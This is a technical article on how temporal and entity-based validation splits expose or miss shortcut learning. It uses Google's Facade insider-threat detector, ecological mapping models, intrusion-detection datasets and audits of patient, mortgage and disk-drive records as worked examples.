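The training data covers one year and ends 90 days before a simulated attack, which serves as the final test. The validation set covers the last two weeks before that attack, so 76 days separate it from the training data. Kantchelian and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it probably helps in two ways. Employees often work on the same task for days or weeks, and the gap prevents validation from starting in the middle of tasks the model has trained on. It also means Google chooses the settings for a model nearly as old as the one in the final test.

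A second search then tunes the two steps that turn event scores into a short list of people. For this search, Google creates 100 artificial attackers by inserting up to 33 actions of each type from one random employee into another's activity. Vizier looks for the settings that place these 100 people closest to the top of the list.

Once the settings are fixed, Google trains the model again without holding out any entities. This makes sense because the detector has to work for the whole company, and it would otherwise ignore half of the names in every description. But the best settings for a quarter of the events and half of the names may not be the best for all of them. For example, a larger dataset can often support a larger network. Kantchelian and colleagues don't report checking whether the settings are still the best after retraining. Google tests the retrained model only on later dates,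 because no held-out entities remain.

### The simulated attack

Fifteen Google employees volunteered to play rogue insiders for two weeks. Most were software engineers, and all knew the company's internal tools. They picked one of four targets outside their normal work: the inner workings of a media-sharing platform, unreleased hardware, AI research, or security research. The organisers gave them no detailed plan or list of files, so that the attacks would be reasonably independent of the detector's design. The volunteers used their existing access and took no data out of the company.

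Investigators then used the volunteers' reports to find 980 attack events in the logs. Of these, 686 were requests to internal websites and services, 258 were visits to documents, and 36 were queries to database tables. The detector had to find them among all other activity at the company. Kantchelian and colleagues assume that analysts review a fixed share of all events, highest scores first, and recognise every attack they see. Because attacks are so rare, the share reviewed is nearly equal to the false positive rate.

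| Share of events reviewed | Events per day | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 in 1,000,000 | Under 80 | The highest-ranked one |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 270 | Four, all aimed at the hardware |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2,700 | Nearly 10% of those aimed at the hardware, and some from two other targets |

The daily figures are based on 10 billion events a year. The paper's headline false positive rate of 0.0003% comes from the first row. That rate is per event, and even at 1 in 100,000 the detector finds only four of the 980, or 0.4%. Kantchelian and colleagues accept missing the others because one discovery would start an investigation that could uncover the rest. Many of the missed events, such as searching the staff directory for people who work on the target, also look innocent on their own.

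Results per employee are easier to relate to an analyst's daily work. In this version of the test, analysts review the ten employees ranked highest on the past week's activity each day, skipping anyone they have reviewed in the previous seven days. They find three or four of the 15 attackers. Ranking employees by their highest, average or total score instead would require orders of magnitude more reviews to find a similar number.

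Fifteen attackers is a small sample. If Facade's true detection rate were one in four and the attackers were independent, it would find anywhere from one to seven of them in about 97% of such exercises. The researchers trained the model five times and report the spread of the results, but this spread only measures the effect of retraining, not the effect of using different volunteers.

The exercise tests the model on later dates but not on unseen people. The volunteers were existing employees, so the model had presumably trained on most of their names as colleagues and as readers of files. The combination of these people with files far from their work was new. This is close to the real threat, since most insiders have been at a company for a while. But the exercise provides little evidence about new employees, and Kantchelian and colleagues don't separate the results for old and new files.

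In one version of the test, Google deliberately broke the order of events by copying the attack events into the training data and labelling them normal. With up to four copies of each event, the detector could still find some attacks at a review rate of 1 in 100,000. With 16 copies it needed a rate of 1 in 10,000, and with 256 or more it did worse than chance. Leaked events lower the score here because the model learns that the attacks are normal. They would probably raise the AUC used to choose settings, because that score measures how well the model recognises real events as real. Splitting the data by date guards against both errors.

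### Models up to a year old

The main model's training data ended 90 days before the simulated attack. To find out how quickly Facade goes out of date, Kantchelian and colleagues trained other models with gaps of 0, 180 and 365 days and ran them on the same attack. Newer models did slightly better when analysts reviewed between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 events. Below 1 in 10,000, where the system has to operate, models of all four ages performed similarly.

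This is a cleaner test of distribution shift than comparing a model's scores in different months. All four models faced the same attacks and background activity, so differences in their scores couldn't come from one month being harder than another. In a year, Google reorganises teams, cancels projects and creates huge numbers of documents, but these changes don't seem to have hurt detection much. This is likely because the descriptions of users and files stay up to date, so only the networks become outdated, and most of the usernames they have learned probably belong to people who still do similar work a year later.

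The test also makes it unlikely that the model relied on patterns specific to the last weeks of training, such as a short-lived project, because it should then have lost much of its ability as the gap grew. The test would not reveal a shortcut that works equally well regardless of the gap. A moderate decline could also easily go unnoticed, because only four attacks rank above the 1 in 100,000 level and at most a few dozen rank above 1 in 10,000.

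### Evidence that the split reveals shortcuts

Kantchelian and colleagues recommend the combined split because, "in our experience", it is effective at revealing when a model has learned a shortcut. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that it detects some instances of shortcut learning. They give no figures for either claim. The paper doesn't report the AUC of any version of Facade on this split or the AUC of the same version on a random split, and it doesn't describe a shortcut that the split caught during development.

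Eight years of experience running a detector is some evidence that the split works, and there are good theoretical reasons to expect it to. But nobody outside Google can tell how often the split has changed a decision, or whether the date cut or the held-out entities mattered more. A useful comparison would score one model on the same later dates with and without the held-out entities, and report the three cells separately. Without that comparison, estimates of the effect's size have to come from other fields, where researchers have published both scores.

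### Is holding out entities too harsh?

Nearly everyone who will open a file at Google next week already works there. A test in which half of the users are new therefore seems unrepresentative, and its scores may be too low. This is a version of Little's complaint that removing all of a person's data from training can create a difference that the full data doesn't contain.

Map-makers, who use "spatial" in its ordinary geographic sense, have argued about the same problem for years. The dispute grew sharper after *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that predicts how much plant material the forests of central Africa contain. The model used satellite and climate data and was trained on measurements of 11.8 million trees. It explained 53% of the variation between places under a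 random split, but 14% when whole areas were held out, and its typical error was then barely smaller than that of always guessing the average.

A second model, given only each place's coordinates, did about as well as the first. The satellite and climate data were also enough to identify a location to within about 25 kilometres. Ploton and colleagues conclude that the first model was mostly identifying each location and copying the values of nearby training points. This is the same shortcut as recognising patients by their walking speed, and the random split had hidden it.

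Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, replied that holding out areas also gives wrong error estimates. They treated an existing map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error over the whole region. They then drew 500 training points, estimated the error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times. The spatial splits overestimated the error whether the points were spread across the region or clustered. The random split was almost exactly right when the points were spread out, but underestimated the error when they were clustered.

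They argue that this happens because removing an area also removes the conditions found there. The model then has to predict for landscapes unlike any in its training data, while most places on the real map have a similar training point nearby. Wadoux and colleagues see no way to keep validation points independent of the training data without forcing the model to extrapolate, so they recommend collecting a new random sample from the whole region instead. However, their spatial tests were severe, with an exclusion distance of 350 kilometres in a region 928 kilometres wide, following the rule Ploton's team had used.

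The replies mostly reject the choice between the two splits. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, argue that validation should reproduce the conditions under which the model is used to make the map. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, tested this by repeating the Amazon simulation with two more arrangements of training points. They measured the distance from each place on the map to the nearest training point, then chose validation sets with similar distances. This gave reliable estimates for scattered, unevenly spread and clustered points. When the model predicted an entirely separate region, every split was too optimistic, including the spatial one. So holding out entities doesn't guarantee a pessimistic score, and the score will be too high if the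 real new entities differ more from the training data than the held-out ones do.

For an access log, the closest equivalent of distance is whether the user and the resource are familiar. Validation should then contain the four combinations in the proportions that occur in use, or correct for the difference afterwards. Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, give a general method for the correction, which weights each validation result by how common that kind of case is in use. Applied to the cells, it amounts to

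$$\text{error in use} = \sum_k q_k\, r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the error rate in cell $k$ and $q_k$ is that cell's share of events in use. Suppose that a detector has the following false positive rates (all of the numbers are invented):

| Cell | False positive rate | Share in use | Share in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 0.01% | 70% | 0% |
| New resource only | 0.02% | 25% | 33.3% |
| New user only | 0.03% | 4% | 33.3% |
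| Both new | 0.10% | 1% | 33.3% |

With the cell shares that a 50% holdout would produce, the validation set gives an error rate of 0.05%. Weighting the cells by their shares in actual use lowers the rate to about 0.014%, so the plain average makes the detector look three and a half times worse than it is. This reweighting works for error rates but not directly for the AUC, which also compares events from different cells.

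For this weighting, Brenning and Suesse require the validation data to include every kind of case that occurs in use. Facade's split doesn't meet this requirement because Google discards events in which both members are known, and no weight can make up for a cell with no events. Since these events already exist, Google could easily keep them as a fourth cell and score them separately. The weighting would still be an imperfect correction, because the candidate models train on fewer events and thinner descriptions than the final one.

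A less precise option is to report scores on both the random and spatial splits and treat them as limits. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) does this for a map of the valley. True performance should lie between the two scores if conditions in use are harder than the random split and easier than the spatial one. The separate-region case in the Amazon simulation shows that these limits can fail.

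The objection is weaker when the aim is to find shortcuts or choose settings. A harsh test can still pick the right version of a model if it lowers every version's score by a similar amount. But if version A is better for familiar users and version B for new ones, a validation set without familiar pairs will favour B, which is the wrong choice when new users are rare. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend validation that matches the conditions of use, both for choosing settings and for estimating accuracy. They make an exception for models meant to explain something, which they say probably need tests that force them to extrapolate. Checking what a detector has learned seems closer to that purpose.

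A company can follow the advice of Wadoux and colleagues on estimating accuracy much more easily than a map-maker can, because it only has to wait a month for a new access log to sample, whereas taking a new random sample of a rainforest requires expeditions. The false positive rate on a random sample of that month's events is an unbiased estimate of the rate for the whole month, with new and familiar users in their real proportions. Google came close to this in its simulated attack by using all the activity during the exercise. The share of attacks that a detector misses is harder to estimate, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks.

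## A model that only matches usernames, and which splits expose it

Kantchelian and colleagues explain what they mean by a shortcut with an extreme example, a model that does almost perfectly on Facade's training task of telling real events from mismatched ones, yet gives every attack the same score as ordinary work. The model is simple enough that we can work out its score under any split by hand.

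The model describes both halves of an event by the username of the person who made it. When Ana opens the budget, the context is "Ana" and the action is also "Ana". Neither half contains anything about the file, or about Ana's job or colleagues. A fixed formula, $h$, assigns each name to one of $M$ rows in a table $w$, where $M$ is much larger than the number of users. Each row holds two or more random non-negative numbers, and the anomaly score is the cosine distance between the two rows:

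$$f(a,c) = d_{\cos}\big(w_{h(p(a))},\; w_{h(p(c))}\big)$$

Here $p(a)$ and $p(c)$ are the usernames attached to the action and the context. Suppose that Ana's row is (0.6, 0.8), Ben's is (1, 0) and Chloe's is (0, 1). The possible scores are then:

| | Ana's action | Ben's action | Chloe's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's context | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ben's context | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe's context | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

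Real events lie on the diagonal and score 0, while mismatched pairs lie off it and score higher, so the model separates the two groups before any training. It fails only when the formula maps both names in a mismatched pair to the same row, which happens with probability $1/M$. Such a pair ties with the real events, and the AUC counts a tie as half, so the AUC is $1 - 1/(2M)$, or 0.9999995 with a million rows.

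If Ana now steals the design file, the log records a real event with her name on both halves, so the model scores it 0. It gives every other real event the same score, so its AUC for detecting theft is 0.5.

The fault is in the descriptions, so more training wouldn't help. Ana makes four of the ten events in the firm's log, so "Ana" appears with "Ana" in 40% of events. If actions and contexts were independent, that would be 16%, so the lift is 2.5. "Ana" never appears with "Ben", so that pair's lift is zero. The username model therefore already puts the pairs with the lowest lift at the top, which is what positive sampling rewards.

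### The same shortcut in a trained model

*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) reports a real experiment that closely resembles this example. The researchers trained models to match photographs with their captions. Their training method, like Facade's, contrasts real pairs with mismatched ones. They printed a different number on each photograph and added the same number to its captions. They left the photographs and captions otherwise unchanged, so a model could still learn to match them by content.

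On test photographs that also carried numbers, both models got a perfect score of 600 (the sum of six percentages). Without the numbers, a model trained from scratch on one of the datasets scored 3.4, compared with 409 for the same model trained on unnumbered data. CLIP, which had been pretrained on a huge collection of images, scored 436, compared with 544 when its further training used unnumbered data. The 436 was also lower than CLIP's score with no extra training, so training with the numbers had removed some of what it had learned earlier.

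When the researchers put numbers on only the photographs or only the captions, the scores hardly changed, because the model had no pairs of numbers to match. Numbers shared by several photographs had an intermediate effect, which grew as the numbers became more distinctive. When several features would solve a task, a model may use the simplest and ignore the others. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) calls this feature suppression.

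The models still scored perfectly on test photographs that were not in their training data. Validating on new entities did not expose the shortcut as long as the identifiers stayed in the input.

### What the username model scores under each split

Kantchelian and colleagues don't work out how their example would perform in validation, but the calculation is short. We assume that $M$ is large enough to ignore the chance of two names sharing a row, and that there are enough users for mismatched pairs to behave like independent draws.

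The model's AUC is 1 under a random split and remains 1 under a temporal holdout, because usernames still match on later dates.

If we hold out Chloe by dropping all of Chloe's training events, but keep the name as a feature in validation, the AUC is still 1. The formula sends "chloe" to the same row on both halves of an event even if the name wasn't in the training data, so the model can match the halves without having trained on Chloe's events.

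The result changes only when the engineers also delete the held-out names from the descriptions, as Google does. Suppose every empty description gets the same default vector. Chloe's context and action both become that vector, so a real event still scores 0. If Dana is held out too, Chloe's context paired with Dana's action also scores 0, because both are the default vector. Among new users, real and mismatched pairs all tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

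Facade's validation set also contains known users opening new files. Their names remain, and the username model ignores the file entirely, so its AUC in this cell is 1. If the three cells are equal in size, two thirds of the events involve a new user. A mismatched pair takes its context from one event and its action from another, so both names are missing with a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. These pairs tie with the real events. In the other 5/9 of cases at least one name survives, the two vectors differ, and the model ranks the pair correctly:

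$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{4}{9}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{5}{9}\times 1 = \tfrac{7}{9} \approx 0.78$$

| Validation data | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random split | 1 |
| Later dates, same users | 1 |
| New users, names kept as features | 1 |
| New users only, names deleted | 0.5 |
| Known users with new files | 1 |
| New users and known users pooled, new names deleted | 0.78 |

The pooled score depends on how much the engineers hold out, even though the model is equally useless in both of these cases. With half of the users and resources held out, the score is 0.78, which looks like that of a mediocre detector that doesn't rely on a shortcut. With a tenth held out, it rises to 0.86 because a smaller share of the validation events involves new users.

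Pooling could also lead an automatic search to choose worse settings. Suppose that version A of a detector ranks a mismatched pair above a real one 80% of the time when both names are missing, and always does so when a name is available to match. Version B ignores names and ranks the pairs correctly 85% of the time in both cases. In the pooled validation set, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.85, so the search would keep A, even though B has the higher AUC on new users (0.85 against 0.80) and A's advantage comes entirely from the shortcut. Facade's engineers tune it on a single AUC, and Kantchelian and colleagues don't mention breaking that number down by cell. Reporting the cells separately would need no new data.

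### The treatment of missing names decides the result

The username model's AUC on the same held-out events was either 1 or 0.5, depending only on how the engineers handled the names. Other common ways of handling unknown users give AUCs in between. If the system hashes new names into 100 shared vectors, two different new users get the same vector 1% of the time, so the AUC is 0.995 and the shortcut stays almost completely hidden.

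Dropping the events would be enough if the model had to learn each match separately. Suppose the user network and the file network each had their own table of random vectors. Ana's rows in the two tables would be unrelated until training made them similar. No training event would have done this for Chloe, so her two rows would still be unrelated in validation, and the AUC among new users would be about 0.5 even with the names left in. Deleting the names therefore matters most when the model can compare two inputs directly, without having learned anything about either.

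The real Facade never puts a user's own name in the context, so it can't match names directly, though it could perhaps do so indirectly. A person's weighted list of colleagues is nearly unique, so a large enough network might learn to recognise Ana from her colleagues and then check for "Ana" among a file's past readers. That has some value in security, since returning to a familiar file is usually innocent, but it would help little with files Ana had never opened. Deleting held-out names from the histories would expose this shortcut too.

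### Timestamps

Kantchelian and colleagues warn that a model can match times just as it can match usernames. Suppose each action's description includes when the action happened, and each user's description includes when the system last updated it. In a real pair, the two times are close together. A mismatched pair may combine an action from Thursday with a user description from the previous Monday. The model can then do well by checking whether the times agree, without learning anything about theft.

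How well this works depends on how often the system updates its descriptions of users. With daily updates and 14 equally busy days of validation data, one in 14 mismatched pairs falls on the same day, so the AUC is $1 - 1/28$, or about 0.96. With hourly updates it would be 0.9985. If the system updated the descriptions only once in the fortnight, all the pairs would tie and the AUC would be 0.5.

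A model can use the days in two ways, and a temporal holdout exposes only one of them. In that one, the model can learn a separate vector for each day in the training data and bring the action's and the context's vectors together when they share a day. Days after the cut have no learned vectors. If they all share a default, the AUC falls to 0.5 on later dates. It stays at 0.96 for new users on old dates, so an entity holdout alone would miss the problem. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) found something similar in network traffic. Two tree-based models given raw timestamps scored 97% and 99% (macro F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms in each class) on whole recordings held out from training, because the attacks had taken place during particular periods.

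Models tied to absolute dates tend to break down after the training period. *Trouble With Time* (2026) describes a model that predicts the date someone first saw a software file, trained on dates from September 2023 to September 2024. Nearly all the test files appeared after that period, but only about 9% of the predictions fell after the last training date. A second model predicted a difference between dates instead. Its errors varied less from month to month but were larger overall, apparently because there was little for it to learn.

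The other way to use the days is to subtract one timestamp from the other. A gap of zero days means the same thing in 2030 as today, so the AUC remains 0.96 on later dates, on new users, and on both together. No combination of date cuts and held-out entities would expose this shortcut.

Facade's design might seem to prevent it, since neither network receives both timestamps. But the dot product at the end can do the subtraction if each network places its date on a circle:

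$$(\cos \omega t,\ \sin \omega t)\cdot(\cos \omega s,\ \sin \omega s) = \cos \omega(t-s)$$

The result depends only on the gap between the times $t$ and $s$, and $\omega$ sets how many days make a full turn. Facade's embeddings can't contain negative numbers, but four non-negative numbers can give the same result. Whether training would find such an encoding depends on how the dates enter the network. *Re3* (2025), which ranks documents partly by how recent they are, rejects subtracting a text model's embeddings of dates, because the model distorts the distances between them. It calculates the gap in days first and then encodes it. A real timestamp shortcut could therefore be partly learned and partly a true subtraction, and a date cut would reveal only some of it.

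### Cookies and browser strings

Requests to internal websites carry a lot of text besides the address. If engineers gave the model all of it as a bag of words, the input would very probably include authentication cookies, which are codes that keep a person logged in, and user-agent strings, which list the browser version and operating system. Kantchelian and colleagues give both as examples of text that can identify a person but is irrelevant to what the person is doing. Web addresses sometimes contain the user's name too.

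Suppose only the action contains the cookie. The network can learn which cookie value goes with which set of colleagues, and so recognise Ana's requests. It has learned no such link for a new user, so an entity holdout exposes the shortcut. A temporal holdout exposes it only if cookies expire. If everyone gets a new cookie each week, the old values are useless after the cut, but the model can still recognise known users on later dates if a cookie lasts a year.

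If the cookie also gets into the context, perhaps because someone adds a summary of yesterday's requests to each user's description, the model can check whether the two codes match, as it did with usernames. Google's procedure deletes only held-out usernames, so the cookie would stay in both descriptions and the AUC for new users would remain near 1. The deletion has to cover every feature that identifies a person, including those that don't look like names.

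User-agent strings are less distinctive than usernames, but they don't need to be unique for matching to work. If there were 50 equally common strings and both descriptions contained them, two random users would share one 2% of the time, and matching the strings would give an AUC of 0.99. Holding out new employees would not lower it, because they use the same browsers as everyone else.

However, removing the strings also discards useful evidence, because a login from an unfamiliar browser can be a sign that an outsider has taken over an account. *Role-based lateral movement detection with unsupervised learning* (2021) mentions an earlier detector that used the strings among other clues. It is probably safer to check for unfamiliar browsers separately, so that the main model can't use the browser to decide whether a pair is real.

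### What a holdout can expose

A holdout of new users, files or later dates exposes a shortcut that relies on facts the model learned about particular people, files or dates in training. It doesn't expose a shortcut based on a relation between the inputs that holds equally for new people, files and dates. One way to check which kind a model uses is to imagine renaming every user throughout the validation data, always replacing "Ana" with the same new name, and moving every date forward by the same amount. If the model's score wouldn't change, testing on new entities and later dates won't expose the shortcut.

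The table applies this to the examples above. "New users" means that the AUC compares new users only with each other.

| Shortcut | Random split | Later dates | New users | New users on later dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching usernames, new names kept | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Matching usernames, new names deleted | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| Learned vector for each day | Hidden | Exposed | Hidden | Exposed |
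| Gap between two timestamps | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Long-lasting cookie, learned for each person | Hidden | Hidden | Exposed | Exposed |
| Same cookie in both descriptions | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

The combined split is worth using because it exposes everything that either holdout exposes alone. But a good score on it shows only that the model has learned something that carries over to new people. That could be "people open the files their colleagues open" or "real pairs have matching timestamps", and we can't tell which from the score.

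Such a relation can be surprising, as a well-known case from image recognition shows. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, trained a network to predict the relative position of two square patches from a photograph, hoping that it would have to learn what objects look like. To stop it from following lines from one patch to the next, they left a gap between the patches and shifted each by a few random pixels. But camera lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves faint green and magenta fringes that vary across the picture. The network learned to use these fringes to locate each patch within the picture, which gave it their relative position.

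This works on any photograph taken with such a lens, so testing on new photographs wouldn't have revealed it. Doersch and colleagues noticed it because the network rated some patches as similar that shared only their position in the frame. They confirmed it by training a second network to predict that position. On the 10% of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the colour difference raised the error to 0.321, so some information about position remained.

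### Finding the shortcuts that a holdout misses

The most direct remedy is to remove the suspect feature and check how the score changes. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that received only port numbers, network addresses and timestamps from Kitsune, a public dataset of network attacks. It scored 0.984 (macro F1), which was suspiciously high for so little information. Kitsune joins recordings from separate sessions, one for each type of attack, and the model had learned to tell the sessions apart by their times. Without the timestamp it scored 0.662. The developers then added an automated check that fails if anyone puts an absolute timestamp back into the training data. A second dataset with timestamps didn't have the problem, so each dataset needs its own test.

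Replacing dates with ages is a common compromise. *ThreatLens* (2026), a system that ranks known software flaws by urgency, removes the flaws' catalogue numbers and all exact dates, but keeps figures such as the number of days since someone first published a way to exploit the flaw. The model can't memorise what happened on a given day, but it can still use the age, which helps indicate the danger. In Facade, the equivalent figure would be the time between an action and the latest update of the user's description, which is the shortcut that still works under every split. Whether a relative time is safe depends on how the training task produces its mismatched pairs.

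Engineers can also change those pairs so that the feature no longer helps. In *Your Temporal Link Predictor Is Blind to Who Is Active* (2026), which concerns models that predict who will interact with whom, each randomly mismatched pair keeps the real pair's time and sender and changes only the receiver, so time alone can't separate real pairs from mismatched ones. Doersch and colleagues similarly took both patches from the same photograph, because patches from different photographs would differ in lighting and colour. For an access log, the equivalent is to swap actions only between events on the same day, which would make the timestamp model score 0.5 under every split.

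Changing the training method instead seems less reliable. The experiment with numbered photographs tested two techniques meant to discourage shortcuts. With the better one, the model trained from scratch scored 275 on unnumbered photographs, up from about 3 but well below the 409 it reached when trained on photographs without numbers. The other technique helped CLIP but not the model trained from scratch.

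If removing a feature is impractical, a baseline given only that feature can show how much it reveals about the label. A model with only the usernames, or only the timestamps, should score about 0.5 in every cell. If it scores 0.96, the full model could be getting most of its score the same way, although this doesn't prove that it is. The username model would fail this check when names are kept, a case the holdout misses.

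Poursafaei and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, use a baseline of this kind called EdgeBank, which stores the pairs that have interacted before and predicts that they will interact again. Models whose performance followed EdgeBank's more closely lost more when they replaced random mismatched pairs with harder ones. EdgeBank measures reliance on memory of familiar pairs, so it can't test predictions for new users, and *Temporal Sheaf Neural Networks with Dynamic Orthogonal Transport* (2026) has to leave it out of its tests on them. All baselines, like removing features, also depend on somebody suspecting the right feature, which nobody did with the coloured fringes.

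Tests on attacks can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. An insider attack is a real event, with the attacker's name, cookie and time on both halves, so any shortcut that only recognises real events will treat it as normal. In Google's simulated attack, a model that only matched usernames would have ranked the 980 attack events at random among the other events. Reviewing one event in 100,000 would then find about 0.01 attack events on average, while Facade found four at that rate. This is the best published evidence that Facade has learned more than a shortcut, but shortcuts may still have lowered the scores of some attacks it missed.

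The attacks have to be carried out from the attacker's own account, which isn't true of the 100 artificial attackers that Google uses for tuning. If their borrowed actions kept any trace of the employees who performed them, a model that only matches usernames would easily find all 100. These attackers are mismatched pairs like those in the training task, so they can't expose such a model either.

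Staged attacks from other companies also have problems. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) tested a detector of suspicious logins on 15 months of company data. The detector caught 94.5% of realistic attack scenarios at a false positive rate of 0.12%. But such figures are reliable only if the data correctly records which events were attacks. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) re-tested three detectors that look for intruders moving from one computer to another. The original papers had reported AUCs between 0.89 and 0.997 on OpTC, a simulated company network with staged attacks, but Larroche got between 0.43 and 0.53, no better than guessing.

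The main difference was in the labels. Earlier researchers had usually labeled every connection from a compromised computer as an attack, including its ordinary traffic, for a total of about 25,000. Larroche could trace only 249 of these to an intruder moving between machines. Under the old labels, a detector could presumably do well just by identifying the compromised computers. Counting all malicious activity, including noisy steps such as scanning the network, brought the AUCs back to between 0.80 and 0.86.

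Another widely used set of staged attacks, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, comes from a single simulated intrusion. Nearly all of its labelled attack events start from one computer, so a detector trained on half of them could find the other half by memorizing that computer. Larroche therefore recommends using the data only for detectors that weren't trained on its attacks.

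## Records of patients, loans and disk drives: separating the effect of date from the effect of identity

A model can recognise whom or what a record belongs to even after names are removed from the log, because ordinary measurements can reveal it, such as a patient's typical heart rate or a disk drive's pattern of wear. Hendel measured how recognisable the records are in seven public datasets, and how much a model's score rises when it has been trained on other records from the same patients, loans or drives it is tested on. Two of the datasets cover intensive-care patients. The others cover disk drives, US mortgages, ships, wind turbines and students' clicks in online courses.

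### Two audits

Hendel's two audits need no model of sepsis, drive failure or any other event. They use only entities with no recorded event.

In the identity audit, a classifier has to tell whether two records come from the same entity. For example, the program pairs a patient's record from hour 10 of a hospital stay with a record from hour 22, either from the same patient or from a different one. The gap is 12 hours in both cases, so the classifier can't use time to distinguish them.

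In the timing audit, the classifier has to tell which of two records from the same patient came first, so knowing the patient's identity doesn't help. Both audits train the classifier on some entities and test it on others.

If nothing in the records identifies the patient, the same-patient record and the other-patient record are interchangeable. Swapping them in every pair gives a dataset that was just as likely to occur. But the swap also reverses every comparison behind the AUC, so an AUC of 0.7 becomes 0.3. The expected value must therefore be one half:

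$$\text{AUC}_{\text{swapped}} = 1 - \text{AUC}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{AUC}_{\text{swapped}}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{AUC}] \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[\text{AUC}] = \tfrac12$$

The same argument applies to the timing audit, where the null hypothesis is that the earlier and later records are interchangeable. It holds for any number of pairs and any classifier that hasn't used the test labels, although the AUC from a single run can be slightly above or below 0.5. For example, the interest rate on a fixed-rate mortgage never changes, and its timing AUC is 0.500.

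An audit AUC can't be compared with a sepsis model's AUC, because the tasks are different. It is also a lower bound, since a better classifier might score higher on the same records.

### How recognisable the records are

| Records | Identity AUC, any other entity | Identity AUC, most similar entities | Timing AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk drives | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.598 |
| Mortgages | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.834 |
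| Intensive care, last value carried forward | 0.993 | 0.977 | About the same as below |
| Ships | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.527 |
| Intensive care, raw values | 0.916 | 0.790 | 0.718 |
| Students' clicks | 0.660 | 0.542 | 0.534 |

A classifier could achieve a high identity AUC just by distinguishing different kinds of entity, such as a tug and a tanker. Hendel therefore repeated the audit with harder comparisons, drawing the other record from one of the five entities with the most similar average measurements. The classifier still recognised individual drives and mortgages almost perfectly. The AUC for students fell nearly to chance, so the classifier had mostly been recognising kinds of student. The result for raw intensive-care records was between these extremes.

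The two intensive-care rows differ only in how they treat missing values. Staff take some measurements only every few hours, so hourly records have many gaps. A common remedy, called carrying forward, is to repeat the last measurement until a new one arrives. The same number then appears in many of a patient's records, which makes them easier to match. A model given only the number of times staff took each measurement in the previous six hours, without the results, still reaches an identity AUC of 0.879.

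Mortgages have the highest timing AUC because the balance and remaining term decrease over time. Without these and the loan's age, the AUC falls to 0.549. In intensive care, most of the timing signal is common to all patients. When Hendel took the later record from a different patient at the matching hour, the AUC was still 0.697, compared with 0.718 when both records came from the same patient. A model can therefore use this signal on patients who were not in its training data.

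### What recognition adds to a score

To measure the effect of recognizing entities, Hendel trained two models and tested them on the same records. Hendel randomly chose a fifth of the entities and set aside about half of their records for testing. One model trained only on records of other entities. For the second model, Hendel replaced some of those training records with the test entities' remaining records. The two training sets had the same numbers of positive and negative examples, so the gap between the models' scores comes from training on the test entities' other records.

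In the simplest version of the task, the model separates records of entities that ever have an event, such as drives that fail, from records of those that don't. Over 200 repetitions, including the test entities in the training data raised the AUC by an average of 0.061 for mortgages, 0.045 for drives and 0.019 for ships. For students, the increase was 0.002, with a range that included zero. For intensive-care patients, it was 0.017 with raw values and 0.120 when Hendel carried values forward without limit.

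A higher identity AUC doesn't always mean a larger gap. Ships have an identity AUC of 0.955 and a gap of 0.019. When Hendel carried the intensive-care values forward for at most six hours, the identity AUC was slightly lower, at 0.946, but the gap was 0.057. Ships that have accidents have only a few records each, which probably limits what a model can learn about them. The audit can therefore show that recognition is possible, but measuring how much it matters requires the controlled comparison.

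### How shared patients can lead to the wrong method

Hendel ran the same comparison on a more realistic task, predicting whether sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will begin within 12 hours. The table compares four ways of handling missing values. The regression estimates each missing value from the patient's other measurements, their most recent earlier values and the measurement counts.

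| Treatment of missing values | AUC, patients shared | AUC, patients held out |
|---|---|---|
| Carry forward without limit | 0.887 | 0.740 |
| Carry forward for up to six hours | 0.816 | 0.706 |
| Estimate by regression | 0.808 | 0.734 |
| Leave missing | 0.724 | 0.694 |

When the same patients appear in the training and test data, carrying past values forward without limit looks 0.163 better than leaving values missing. The gain shrinks to 0.046 when the test patients are held out of training, so the method does help on new patients, but testing on shared patients exaggerates its benefit more than threefold.

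The exaggeration matters most when a hospital has to choose between carrying forward and the regression. With shared patients, unlimited carrying forward is 0.079 better than the regression, which would probably settle the choice. On new patients it is only 0.006 better, too little to outweigh even a minor practical drawback. Carrying forward with a six-hour limit looks about as good as the regression with shared patients, but the regression is 0.028 better on new ones.

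The second intensive-care dataset, with death in hospital as the event, gave a similar result. Carrying values forward scored 0.150 higher than using raw values with shared patients, and 0.068 higher with patients held out. The two datasets share a source hospital, so this isn't fully independent confirmation.

### A date cut leaves the same drives on both sides

In these comparisons, the training data could include a patient's later hours. Splitting by date prevents that, but 95% of the drives and 75% of the loans still have records both before and after the cutoff.

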